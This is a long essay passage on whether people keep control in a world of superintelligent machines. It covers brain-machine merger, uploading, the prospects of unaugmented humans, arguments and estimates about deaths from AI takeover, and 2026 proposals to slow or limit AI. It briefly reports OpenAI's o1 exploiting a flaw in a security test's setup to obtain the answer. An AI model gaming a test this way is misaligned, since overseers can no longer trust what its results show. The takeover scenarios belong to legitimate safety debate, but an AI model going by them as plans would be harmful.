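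The device Sutskever describes does not exist. Neuralink's implant reads signals from the brain, while Sutskever's would also have to put understanding into it. Jiang argues that nobody could copy a pianist's skill into another brain this way, because the skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Sutskever's device would need to transfer facts and ideas, and Jiang leaves open whether that is possible. Even if it is, the person receiving them would still have to think with them. If her biological brain did the thinking, she would be about as slow as before. If the machine part did it, she would understand the situation only in the sense that part of her did.

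### What happened to chess teams

Chess players have tried a loose version of this partnership, much as Vinge suggested. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online tournament was open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it against grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer mattered more than a strong player or a powerful machine.

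For some years people took this as a sign that humans would always add something. But engines kept improving, and there were fewer and fewer positions in which a person could find a better move than the engine's. In 2017 AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest engines in a long match. People still use engines in correspondence chess, where the main federation allows it, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. This may be partly because chess is a draw when both sides play well, but if some people added much more than others to the same engines, they should still win more often. In experiments on human-AI teams in other fields, people also help less as the machine improves.

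Choosing goals is an important part of control, however, and chess teams don't test it because the rules fix the goal. A government has to choose between more growth and cleaner rivers before anyone can work out the best way to pursue its choice. Chess teams show how quickly people can become unnecessary for finding the means to a goal, but not that machines would choose better goals.

### Passengers in their own heads

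Kurzweil expects people to stay involved by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots in the brain will connect it to remote computers. Nobody has built robots that can do this. He also predicts that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He regards the machines as an extension of the people who use them, so in his view a gain in machine intelligence would also be a gain in human intelligence.

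If a person's mind grew a millionfold and all the growth was machine thinking, the biological part would do about a millionth of the work. People would nominally be more powerful, but the human part of each might no longer affect what the whole decided, so people could become passengers in their own minds instead of in society.

Suppose a member of parliament has merged with a machine, and her machine part favours a bill that makes her biological part uneasy. If the unease can stop her from voting for the bill, her biological part still has some control. But if the machine part can talk her out of the unease or switch it off, it is hard to say what control she has left. Keeping the veto would also put her at a disadvantage against faster competitors, because a machine part that thinks a million times as fast could do the equivalent of more than 11 days of human thinking during one second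 of hesitation.

The main reply is that a slow part of a system can set the aims of a faster part. The human brain may already work this way, with a slow stream of conscious choices directing a much larger system for seeing, hearing and moving. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the podcast with Sutskever, pointed out that very old parts of the brain still steer newer and cleverer ones. The brainstem can make a person want a successful career even though it cannot work out what success means in a modern one.

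This is good evidence that aims can come from the less intelligent part of a mind. It is less clear that engineers could build a mind that works this way. Sutskever replied that how evolution encoded such complicated desires is "really mysterious", and engineers can't copy a method they don't understand. The newer parts of the brain also don't always carry out the aims of the older parts. People use contraception to enjoy sex without having children, even though sex evolved to be pleasant because it produces children. A machine part might likewise keep the human part content without doing what the human part wanted.

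### Moving the mind to a computer

Uploading would remove the slow biological part. At 1,000 times human speed, an uploaded person could read the 500-page plan in under 40 seconds, and the limit of 10 bits a second would rise to 10,000.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers saw four possibilities for people in a world with superhuman machines: they could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors or become superintelligent themselves. Living as inferiors is close to what the passenger claim describes. Chalmers preferred that people become superintelligent, but he thought they would probably have to give up their biological brains to match machines in speed and capacity, because a brain with machine additions would still have a slow biological core.

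He then asked whether an upload would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to vanish during the process, either all at once or little by little. It would be strange for one neuron to make all the difference, or for experience to fade while the person sincerely said that nothing had changed. Chalmers concluded that consciousness would most likely stay. People who think consciousness depends on biology would dispute the argument's assumption that a chip can do everything important that a neuron does.

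Uploading is a very long way off at the present pace. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and in 2024 a large team published that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. The number of neurons mapped doubled about every four years. A human brain has about 86 billion, so at that rate a human map would take more than 80 years. A working mind would also require more than a map, which leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly neurons affect one another. AI could speed up the work enormously, but an AI that could cut 80 years to five would probably have passed people in many other fields already. People could then upload only with the help of the AIs they were trying to catch up with, and only if those AIs or their owners agreed.

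### Schneider's doubt

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person who was augmented would survive. In *Artificial You* (2019) she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition has his mind copied into an android. Afterwards he is still in his old body, and the android has his memories and plans. The copy is clearly someone else. The android would have been exactly the same if the scan had killed him, so it is hard to see why his death would have turned it into him.

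Chalmers took seriously the risk that an upload would not be the original person, and thought that gradual replacement was the safest way to upload. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of a brain each month for 100 months while the person stays awake and active. It would be odd to say that the person died in any particular month. Schneider is not reassured, because many small changes can together end a person's existence even if no single change does. Kurzweil's merger raises the same worry, since someone who keeps adding machine parts may eventually stop being the same person. Nobody knows how to test whether the person has survived, since an upload would remember being the original either way.

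Vinge also thought that even a mind that survived would have to grow, because one that stayed the same size would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years. But he wondered what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be.

Whether uploading preserves the person is a matter of life and death for someone deciding whether to upload. It matters less for the passenger claim, because humanity could keep control through its successors, as it does when children take over from their parents. If Schneider is right, people who uploaded to avoid becoming passengers would die, and copies with their values would have control. Some people would accept that as a kind of inheritance, while others would think they were giving up their lives to be replaced by something that resembles them.

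### Whether competition would let fast minds stay human

Uploads could think as fast as machines, but they would face the competition that Bostrom described, in which minds that give up human habits grow faster than the rest. Suppose two groups of uploads start at equal size in an economy that doubles every month, like the one Hanson imagines. One group works all the time and doubles with the economy. The other spends a quarter of its time on friends, music and rest, and grows by 75% a month. In just under three years, the second group would make up 1% of the total.

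The uploads might be able to prevent this. At 1,000 times human speed, those three years would feel like almost 3,000, which would give them a long time to notice the problem and agree to limit working hours. The agreement would be easier to enforce if every upload ran on computers that an inspector could check. But the uploads would have to reach it early, while minds that valued rest were still common enough to insist on it.

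A harder problem is competition from machines that were never human. An upload would carry a whole human brain into every job, including the parts that recognise faces and remember childhood holidays. A program built for accounting could do the same work without these parts, using far less computing. Uploads could cut out the parts they did not need, but then they would end up like Bostrom's outsourcers. To stay human, they would need protection from minds that need less computing, as biological people would. Uploads would have a better chance of securing it because they would think fast enough to follow what the machines were doing and object in time. People who declined to upload, or could not afford to, would have to hope that uploads also objected on their behalf.

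## What could become of people who stay unaugmented

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil uses the term MOSH, short for "mostly original substrate human", for someone who declines to merge with machines or cannot afford to. He expected that by 2099 people without implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who had them. If augmentation arrives late or never works, everyone will be a MOSH, so the prospects of MOSHs matter to more people than the few who refuse it.

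Proposals for their future differ mainly in who decides what happens to them and whether they can leave the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Can people leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected wards | A superintelligence that looks after them | They can choose among the lives it offers, but cannot live outside its rule |
| Self-governing reserve | The people inside, within limits that outsiders set | Only if the outsiders agree |
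| Owners living on capital | Each owner, as long as courts protect property | Yes, if they can pay for another way to live |
| Dependants kept for use or affection | Whoever needs or likes them | Probably not, because they could not support themselves |
| Displacement | Whoever takes their land and energy | They cannot stay, and may have nowhere to go |

### Wards and reserves

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures with advanced AI. In one, which he calls "benevolent dictator", a superintelligence works out what makes people flourish and divides the Earth into sectors to suit different tastes. Someone might spend a week learning physics in the knowledge sector and then go to the beach in another. The AI has ended disease and poverty. In every sector it forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence.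 People can change sectors whenever they like, but they have no say in where humanity is going. Tegmark expects many of them to be dissatisfied, including some who want more children than the AI allows.

The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that for people to have a good future under superintelligence, the machine would have to take good care of them and also pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Growiec thinks nobody can know this fully, because people discover some of their aims only when technology brings them within reach. The machine would have to keep improving its understanding and never start increasing its own control at people's expense, and he says nobody knows how to achieve this.

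Growiec also has an intuition, which he says he cannot prove, that people would refuse to give up control even on reflection. If so, a superintelligence that served human wishes would have to hand decisions back to people, and Tegmark's dictator would be failing at its task however comfortable it made them. His evidence is that people constantly seek survival, resources, efficiency and new ideas. But he admits that these help with almost any aim, so seeking them doesn't show that people value control for its own sake.

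People would decide more for themselves in Tegmark's "gatekeeper" scenario. The superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise leaves humanity alone, so people can pass bad laws and learn from them. But the gatekeeper could widen its ban at any time, so their self-government would still depend on its restraint.

People living in a reserve would also need resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence keeps humanity at all, it could do so about as well as the resources it allots allow. If the allotment could support ten times today's population, a population growing by 1% a year would reach that limit in about 230 years. People could then have fewer children or accept lower living standards, but only the superintelligence could increase the allotment.

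### Owners, servants and plants

Hanson's retirees would live on property instead of an allotment. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" similarly puts people, uploads and machines under the same property law. Someone who inherited land could lease part of it to machines and live on the rent, but people born without land would have nothing to lease. A clever machine might also talk a landowner into signing her land away. A law against selling land would protect her from this, but it would also stop her from selling to pay for augmentation.

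Other writers hope that machines will find people useful. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, imagines an AI of middling intelligence that secretly makes people its servants. It has them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, and carry phones that record what they say. Stock points out that people already do all this and think it was their own idea. He sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

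In Stock's joke, the AI leaves the mining to people because it is too messy for robots, so better robots would put the people out of work. Stock also describes how an AI that had tired of people could get rid of them, although he doesn't expect this. It would wait a century, while people came to rely on it for transport, trade and food, and then switch itself off. People who depended on it that heavily couldn't leave the arrangement either, because they would lose the same things.

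In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times as fast as humans and to see humans much as humans see plants. He thought these machines would still need people and want to preserve life on Earth, because life keeps the planet cool enough for machines too. This is a better reason to keep forests and ocean algae than to keep people, because human activity has been warming the planet.

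Machines might also keep people out of affection. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that people could become the robots' pampered pets, and that this would be good for them. But affection does not always leave an animal unchanged. Breeders who are fond of pugs have given them such flat faces that many of the dogs struggle to breathe.

### Benford's view that most people would barely notice

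Commenting on Vinge's idea of the singularity in 1998, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford predicted that most of humanity would take no part in it. Nothing works perfectly, he argued, so breakdowns and power failures would interrupt any small group that tried to race ahead. If some people did pass beyond ordinary understanding, everyone else would barely be aware of it. Those who advanced would still have to deal with the rest of humanity, because they would need physical supplies and protection from people who envied them.

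On this view, unaugmented people would live alongside the superintelligent, not under their care, and would keep running their own affairs. This depends on the superintelligent needing other people to run mines and power stations, which they would not if robots did that work. It also depends on the superintelligent staying out of unaugmented people's way, which they may not do because computers need energy and space.

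Stock thinks AI would prefer to live in space, since it does best in a cold vacuum and "abhors water". But a vacuum makes cooling harder, because a computer there has no air or water to carry heat away and has to radiate it. A surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of panels radiating from both sides. Machines might still move to space for the sunlight, but they would start out on Earth, among people.

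### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Suppose machines eventually surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To spare the Earth, they would have to leave a gap in the collectors. The share of sunlight they would lose is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as the Earth's orbit:

(π × 6,371² km²) / (4π × 149,600,000² km²) ≈ 0.00000000045

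The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because it would give up so little sunlight by doing so.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave people the Earth's sunlight just because it could easily do without it. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, is about $77, and he will not give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. People could not rely on trading their work for the sunlight, either. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but one side may still gain more by taking what the other has. If people could use the sunlight to make goods worth $10 to a machine, and the machine could use it to make goods worth $77, the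 machine would do better by taking it.

This reply assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the light it could get. Yudkowsky expects developers to keep replacing easygoing systems with more tenacious ones, because tenacity solves hard problems. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test's setup, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a system persistent, but much weaker evidence of a limitless appetite, because the task ended once o1 had the answer. Still, even one superintelligence with such an appetite would threaten the Earth unless others restrained it.

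Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that a superintelligence would need a reason to spare people, but argue that a very small reason would be enough. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them for their resources. Paul Christiano replies in a comment that complete indifference is unlikely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks most minds have messy preferences, so an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that made it.

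Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI that cared a little about humans could still do them great harm. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise change them to suit its taste. It might also hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. These examples show that people could survive and still have terrible lives, but they give much less reason to think that people would die. Soares and Yudkowsky nevertheless call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*.

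An AI might also spare people for the sake of trade with others, even if the people themselves had nothing to offer. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggests that it might one day meet aliens who cared about humans and would give it something in return for keeping them alive, though nobody knows whether such aliens exist.

An AI might also spare people for fear of setting a precedent. If it destroyed a weaker civilisation, a stronger power it met later might judge it for this. If it saw a one in a million chance that such a power would take 1% of everything it had as punishment, its expected loss would be one part in 100 million, about 22 times what it would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But chances this small can support almost any conclusion, since some other power might punish it for wasting energy on people. A precedent would matter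 more among many AIs of different strengths, each of which needed the others to follow common rules.

A superintelligence would also have a reason to get rid of people that is unrelated to sunlight. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. A commenter answers that assigning several AI guards to every person would take very few resources. The guards might well save people's lives, but people under such guard would hardly be governing themselves.

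### Why the early years on Earth matter more

Machines would give up the most energy relative to their supply by sparing people at the beginning, when they have the least. People now use about 20 terawatts. A machine economy that had another 20 terawatts could double its supply by taking theirs. Once it had all the Sun's light, the same 20 terawatts would be about one part in 19 trillion of its supply. Comparing human energy use with the Sun's total output therefore understates what machines would give up at first.

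Machines could also make the Earth unlivable even if they had no use for anything people had. Nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. If they began with 20 terawatts and doubled their use every year, after six years their waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which could warm the planet by around 2°C over time. After nine years the waste heat would equal about 8%, and much of the Earth would eventually become too hot for people. Christiano considers this kind of damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

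The machines could avoid it by growing more slowly until they had moved their industry into space. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay their expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. A patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay reduces the farthest distance a ship could ever reach by about one light-year. That limit is now about 16 billion light-years, so a year's delay would put about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range.

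Machines would lose much more by waiting if they were competing with each other. Suppose two equally large AIs each double in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will end up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Rivals that could make a binding agreement to pause together would avoid most of this loss.

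Greenblatt guesses that if AI did take over, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects people to fight back rather than let machines kill them by accident, so he thinks either relatively few people would die or everyone would. Both describe hostile takeovers. If people lost control gradually, machines would have less reason to kill anyone to gain power, but they might still overheat the planet.

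Even an AI that wanted to save people might not let them stay as they were. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the machines' eventual resources, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to give up the smaller share might scan everyone and then use the planet for something else. Greenblatt counts this as killing anyone who would not have accepted it. A commenter on *On eating the sun* expects that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want children.

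### Equality between augmented and unaugmented people

Augmented humans might treat the unaugmented better than machines would, because they would remember being unaugmented and many would have parents or children who still were. But they might not think everyone should have an equal vote. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and many British graduates had a second vote in general elections until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

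The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that greater abilities would not give augmented people a higher moral status. He thinks anyone who can reason about how to act has passed the threshold for counting fully as a person. Democracies treat voting similarly, since a professor and someone who left school at 16 have one vote each. But they also exclude children, mainly because children have poor judgment, and augmented adults might come to say the same of unaugmented adults.

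Equal votes would do little to protect unaugmented people if uploads could copy themselves and every copy could vote. If the number of copies of one upload doubled every day, they would have more votes than all of humanity after 33 days. A country could give all copies of one person a single shared vote, but copies that had lived apart for years would have good reason to object.

If augmentation were expensive, the children of rich families would pull ahead and earn more, and could then buy the next improvement. Governments could prevent this by paying for everyone's augmentation, as they do with schools. But if nearly everyone accepted, employers would start to expect it. People without a smartphone can similarly find it hard to use a bank or park a car, even though no law requires them to own one.

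A right to stay unaugmented would therefore have to cover more than refusing an operation. People would need enough time to read a contract before it took effect, officials who could explain the law at a pace they could follow, and a way to earn or receive an income without an implant. They should probably also be able to choose augmentation later. Otherwise parents who refused it for a young child might be deciding for her whole life.

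### Whether the right could be enforced

The Amish show that a minority can turn down modern technology for generations. About 400,000 of them live in North America, most without cars or mains electricity. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, despite a state law requiring them to stay longer. But the judges were not Amish, and the police who protect Amish farms use the technology that the Amish refuse. The arrangement lasts because other Americans tolerate it and do not badly want what the Amish have.

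The Sioux did have something other Americans wanted. In an 1868 treaty the United States reserved the Black Hills for them and promised to take no more of their land unless three quarters of their adult men signed. Then an army expedition found gold there. Congress took the hills in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

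Unaugmented people might be forced off their land, as the Sioux were, while machines or augmented people still wanted the Earth's land and energy. Once most of that competing industry had moved into space, they might be largely left alone, like the Amish. Their best chance of securing their rights would come before either stage, while they still ran the courts and power stations. Even then, they would later depend on someone more powerful to honor those rights, because they could no longer enforce them themselves.

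## Proposals for keeping people in charge

At the end of 2026, people still run the courts and power stations, so they do not yet have to rely on anyone's goodwill. Most proposals for keeping it that way follow one of four strategies.

| Strategy | Cause of lost control it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Not building superintelligence, or building it later | The gap in ability between people and machines | Delegation to machines that already exist |
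| Building machines that only serve | Machines with aims of their own, and people's lack of time to defend their interests | Dependence on work that people cannot check |
| Setting the destination once and letting machines drive | Competition that takes the future somewhere nobody chose | People's inability to change course later |
| Giving people the final say by law | The replacement of people in offices, firms and courts | The gap in ability, and agenda control |

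A city budget shows how the proposals differ. Suppose a city spends $2 billion a year. Its officials take four months to draft a budget, which an elected council then amends and passes. A superintelligent system could draft one in an hour and provide the same services for $80 million less a year.

### Not building superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asks governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He thinks the race between companies and countries has "an inevitable winner: AI itself", because AI would replace people in the economy and eventually in control of civilisation. His limits would still allow a large industry making AI for medicine, research and consumer products. People could later choose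 to go further if they had strong safety guarantees.

Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on computing power, stricter liability for developers, and safety standards. The limits on computing are probably the easiest to enforce, because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. But a fixed limit would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after five years developers could stay within the limit and train a system that would take 32 times the limit today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller computers.

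Aguirre points out that governments have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons despite a treaty against their spread. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for it. Few companies stood to make money from gene-edited babies, whereas AI companies expect to make a great deal from superintelligence.

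In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, who ten years earlier had thought that life as a robot's pet might be good for people. The requirement for public support matters for the passenger claim because a superintelligence might be safe and still leave people with nothing to decide, and the public could reject it for that reason.

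Under a ban, the city's officials would keep drafting the budget and the council would forgo the $80 million. But the officials might still use today's AI systems to summarise what each department wants. If a summary left out the cheapest way to run the buses, the system would have shaped the budget without being superintelligent. A ban would keep the gap in ability between people and AI from growing, but people could still give up their influence to the AI systems they already have.

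### The 2026 campaign to slow down

Most of the AI developers who called for restraint in 2026 wanted to slow AI development rather than ban it. According to a copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 1,134 people had signed a public statement for employees of leading AI companies by 28 July. Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and their governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, perhaps over a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador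 que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who let others see what the company is doing but do not slow it down. Amodei thought the companies would need an exemption from American competition law before they could discuss a joint slowdown.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed the essay. But Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives did sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

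OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing more advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

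On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to relax the restriction as safety measures and human abilities improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* also quotes Altman as saying "I don't want to be a Labrador", a fate close to the one Butler predicted for people in 1863.

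Altman argues that people may be unable to control systems "vastly beyond our understanding". Robin Hanson questioned a similar assumption in a 1998 reply to Vinge, saying that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one person to understand. Humanity as a whole could therefore understand a machine smarter than any individual, given time.

OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity to measure how intelligent a model is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than people did, so human performance on this measure gives no obvious threshold for a model's intelligence. Developers can also make a model more capable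 by training it to carry out tasks, which doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of text.

OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests and base the first threshold mainly on whether people can monitor the model. Monitoring is getting harder because newer models do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". This seems harsh, but Altman himself describes it as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

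On the same day Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He still considers a full stop neither realistic nor desirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists what he wants the law to require:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new model or uses it internally, as well as before release
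- outside tests and audits, with power for the authorities to block a dangerous model
- independent evaluators inside companies
- safety standards that depend on how capable a model is
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models. A wait would matter most when AI was improving fastest. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a sixth if each model took a year to build, but would make it seven times as long if AI cut the work to ten days. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would limit a company to at most about six cycles a year in which each model helped to build the next, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. People would have time to study each model before it shaped its successor. Older models could keep working during the wait, though, so progress would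 slow less than these figures suggest.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small, because even the best current practice may be far from good enough.

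Slowing down also does not settle who will be in charge at the end. By November, some critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", or planning to let AI take over eventually. In *AI #196*, Zvi replies that Anthropic has no plan at all. He adds that if people cannot build very powerful AI without handing power to it, perhaps they should not build it.

### Machines that only serve

Developers who did build superintelligence might try to give it no aims of its own. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained this idea of "tool AI" with the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also promotes "Tool AI" as the alternative to machines that replace people.

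The city's councillors could use such a tool to ask what would happen if they moved $10 million from road repairs to libraries, and see the likely effect on potholes and opening hours. They would make every decision themselves, but 20 yes-or-no choices of this kind can combine in more than a million ways, so they would soon ask the tool which combination it recommended. A tool that nobody could check would then have agenda control. A city that always accepted the recommendation would save time by letting the tool carry it out, so tools could turn into agents without anyone deciding that they should.

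Other proposals, such as AI Frontiers' legislature of personal AIs, would let machines act, but only on behalf of the person they serve. Such representatives could also bargain. Suppose the council plans to close a swimming pool that costs $3 million a year. Ten thousand swimmers would each pay $400 a year to keep it, or $4 million in all, but they are unlikely to meet and agree on who should pay what. Their AI representatives could agree in minutes and offer the council a deal that left other residents no worse off. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts this way if bargaining cost nothing. AI representatives could greatly reduce that cost, which would help people who lose influence today because they have no time to attend meetings.

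But bargaining favours people who have something to offer. One resident willing to pay $5 million to turn the pool into a private marina would outbid all 10,000 swimmers. If machines did nearly all the work and most people owned little, even a brilliant representative would have little to bargain with. Votes do not depend on wealth, so representatives that cast votes would protect poor people better than representatives that made deals.

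The representatives would also have to be loyal. A representative that made 10,000 decisions a year and followed its user's wishes in 99.9% of them would still go against those wishes ten times a year. In *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026), Nisan Stiennon, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks developers probably won't have solved this problem by the time AI is powerful enough for it to matter. And if representatives were both loyal and very capable, their users might end up like the people in Sutskever's example, who read a short report and tell the machine to keep up the good work. Users keep their agency only if they sometimes send the report back and the machine then does something different.

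### Setting the destination once

People might let machines run everything as long as people had chosen the goals. Bostrom described such a future in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Vinge had said that nobody could know what would come after it. Bostrom answered that a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not change its most basic values later. He thought the idea that a clever enough machine must rebel and find a worthier purpose came from human psychology. In his view, a superintelligence built to turn as much matter as possible into park benches would pursue that goal.

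People could therefore predict much about the future from the values that influential people are likely to hold when they build the first superintelligence. Each set of values leads to a different end state, which contains as much as possible of what those people valued. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once the world is on one of these tracks, it will follow it to the end.

One machine with fixed values could prevent the competition that people fear will take civilisation somewhere nobody chose. This strategy would fail if developers could not give the machine the values they intended, which they still cannot do reliably. It would also let only a few influential people choose civilisation's direction, so everyone else would be a passenger from the start. Even those few people might not know what they were choosing. Bostrom acknowledged that it could be hard to work out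 what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like, or to imagine living in it.

Yudkowsky proposed that a machine act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. It would act where those wishes agreed. He intended this partly to stop a few programmers from deciding for everyone. He wanted humanity to stay in charge of its own destiny, so the machine could replace its first instructions if people would want that on reflection.

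People's wishes might not agree even then. Voters could be caught in a cycle like the one on the nine-member committee, where each option had a majority against it. Better information would not end the cycle if none of them were mistaken about the facts, and the machine would have to leave the matter alone or settle it some other way. People also could not easily correct a machine that had extrapolated their wishes badly. If they objected to its plans, it could reply that they would change their minds if they knew more, and nobody could tell whether that was true.

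People who set a machine's goal exercise agency at least once, but whether they keep it depends on what they can still change. Suppose that in 2030 a city council tells a machine to maximise residents' health and income, and gives up the power to change the instruction. By 2060 residents may care more about keeping the river wild than about getting richer. They could still elect a council, but it would have nothing left to decide. The voters of 2030 would have had a say in the city's future only once, and residents born later would never have had one.

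To limit this kind of control by earlier generations, English law generally allows the terms of a private trust to tie up property for no more than 125 years. Germany's constitution permanently rules out some changes, but it does so to protect human dignity and democracy, so voters can still change nearly everything else. A superintelligence instructed to keep people able to choose would similarly leave later generations a good deal of agency, whereas one instructed to maximise income would not.

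Making the result permanent also makes any mistakes in it permanent. If the founders had to answer 20 important moral questions and had a 95% chance of getting each one right, they would have about a 36% chance of getting them all right. People who can change course can correct mistakes as they discover them, but they can also undo what the founders got right. That risk is the main argument for making some things permanent.

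### Human primacy in law

Dean Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI and previously advised the White House on AI. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, he argued against the belief that people will inevitably lose control. An essay version, *The Silent Consensus*, appeared on OpenAI's website with a note that it gives his views and not necessarily the company's.

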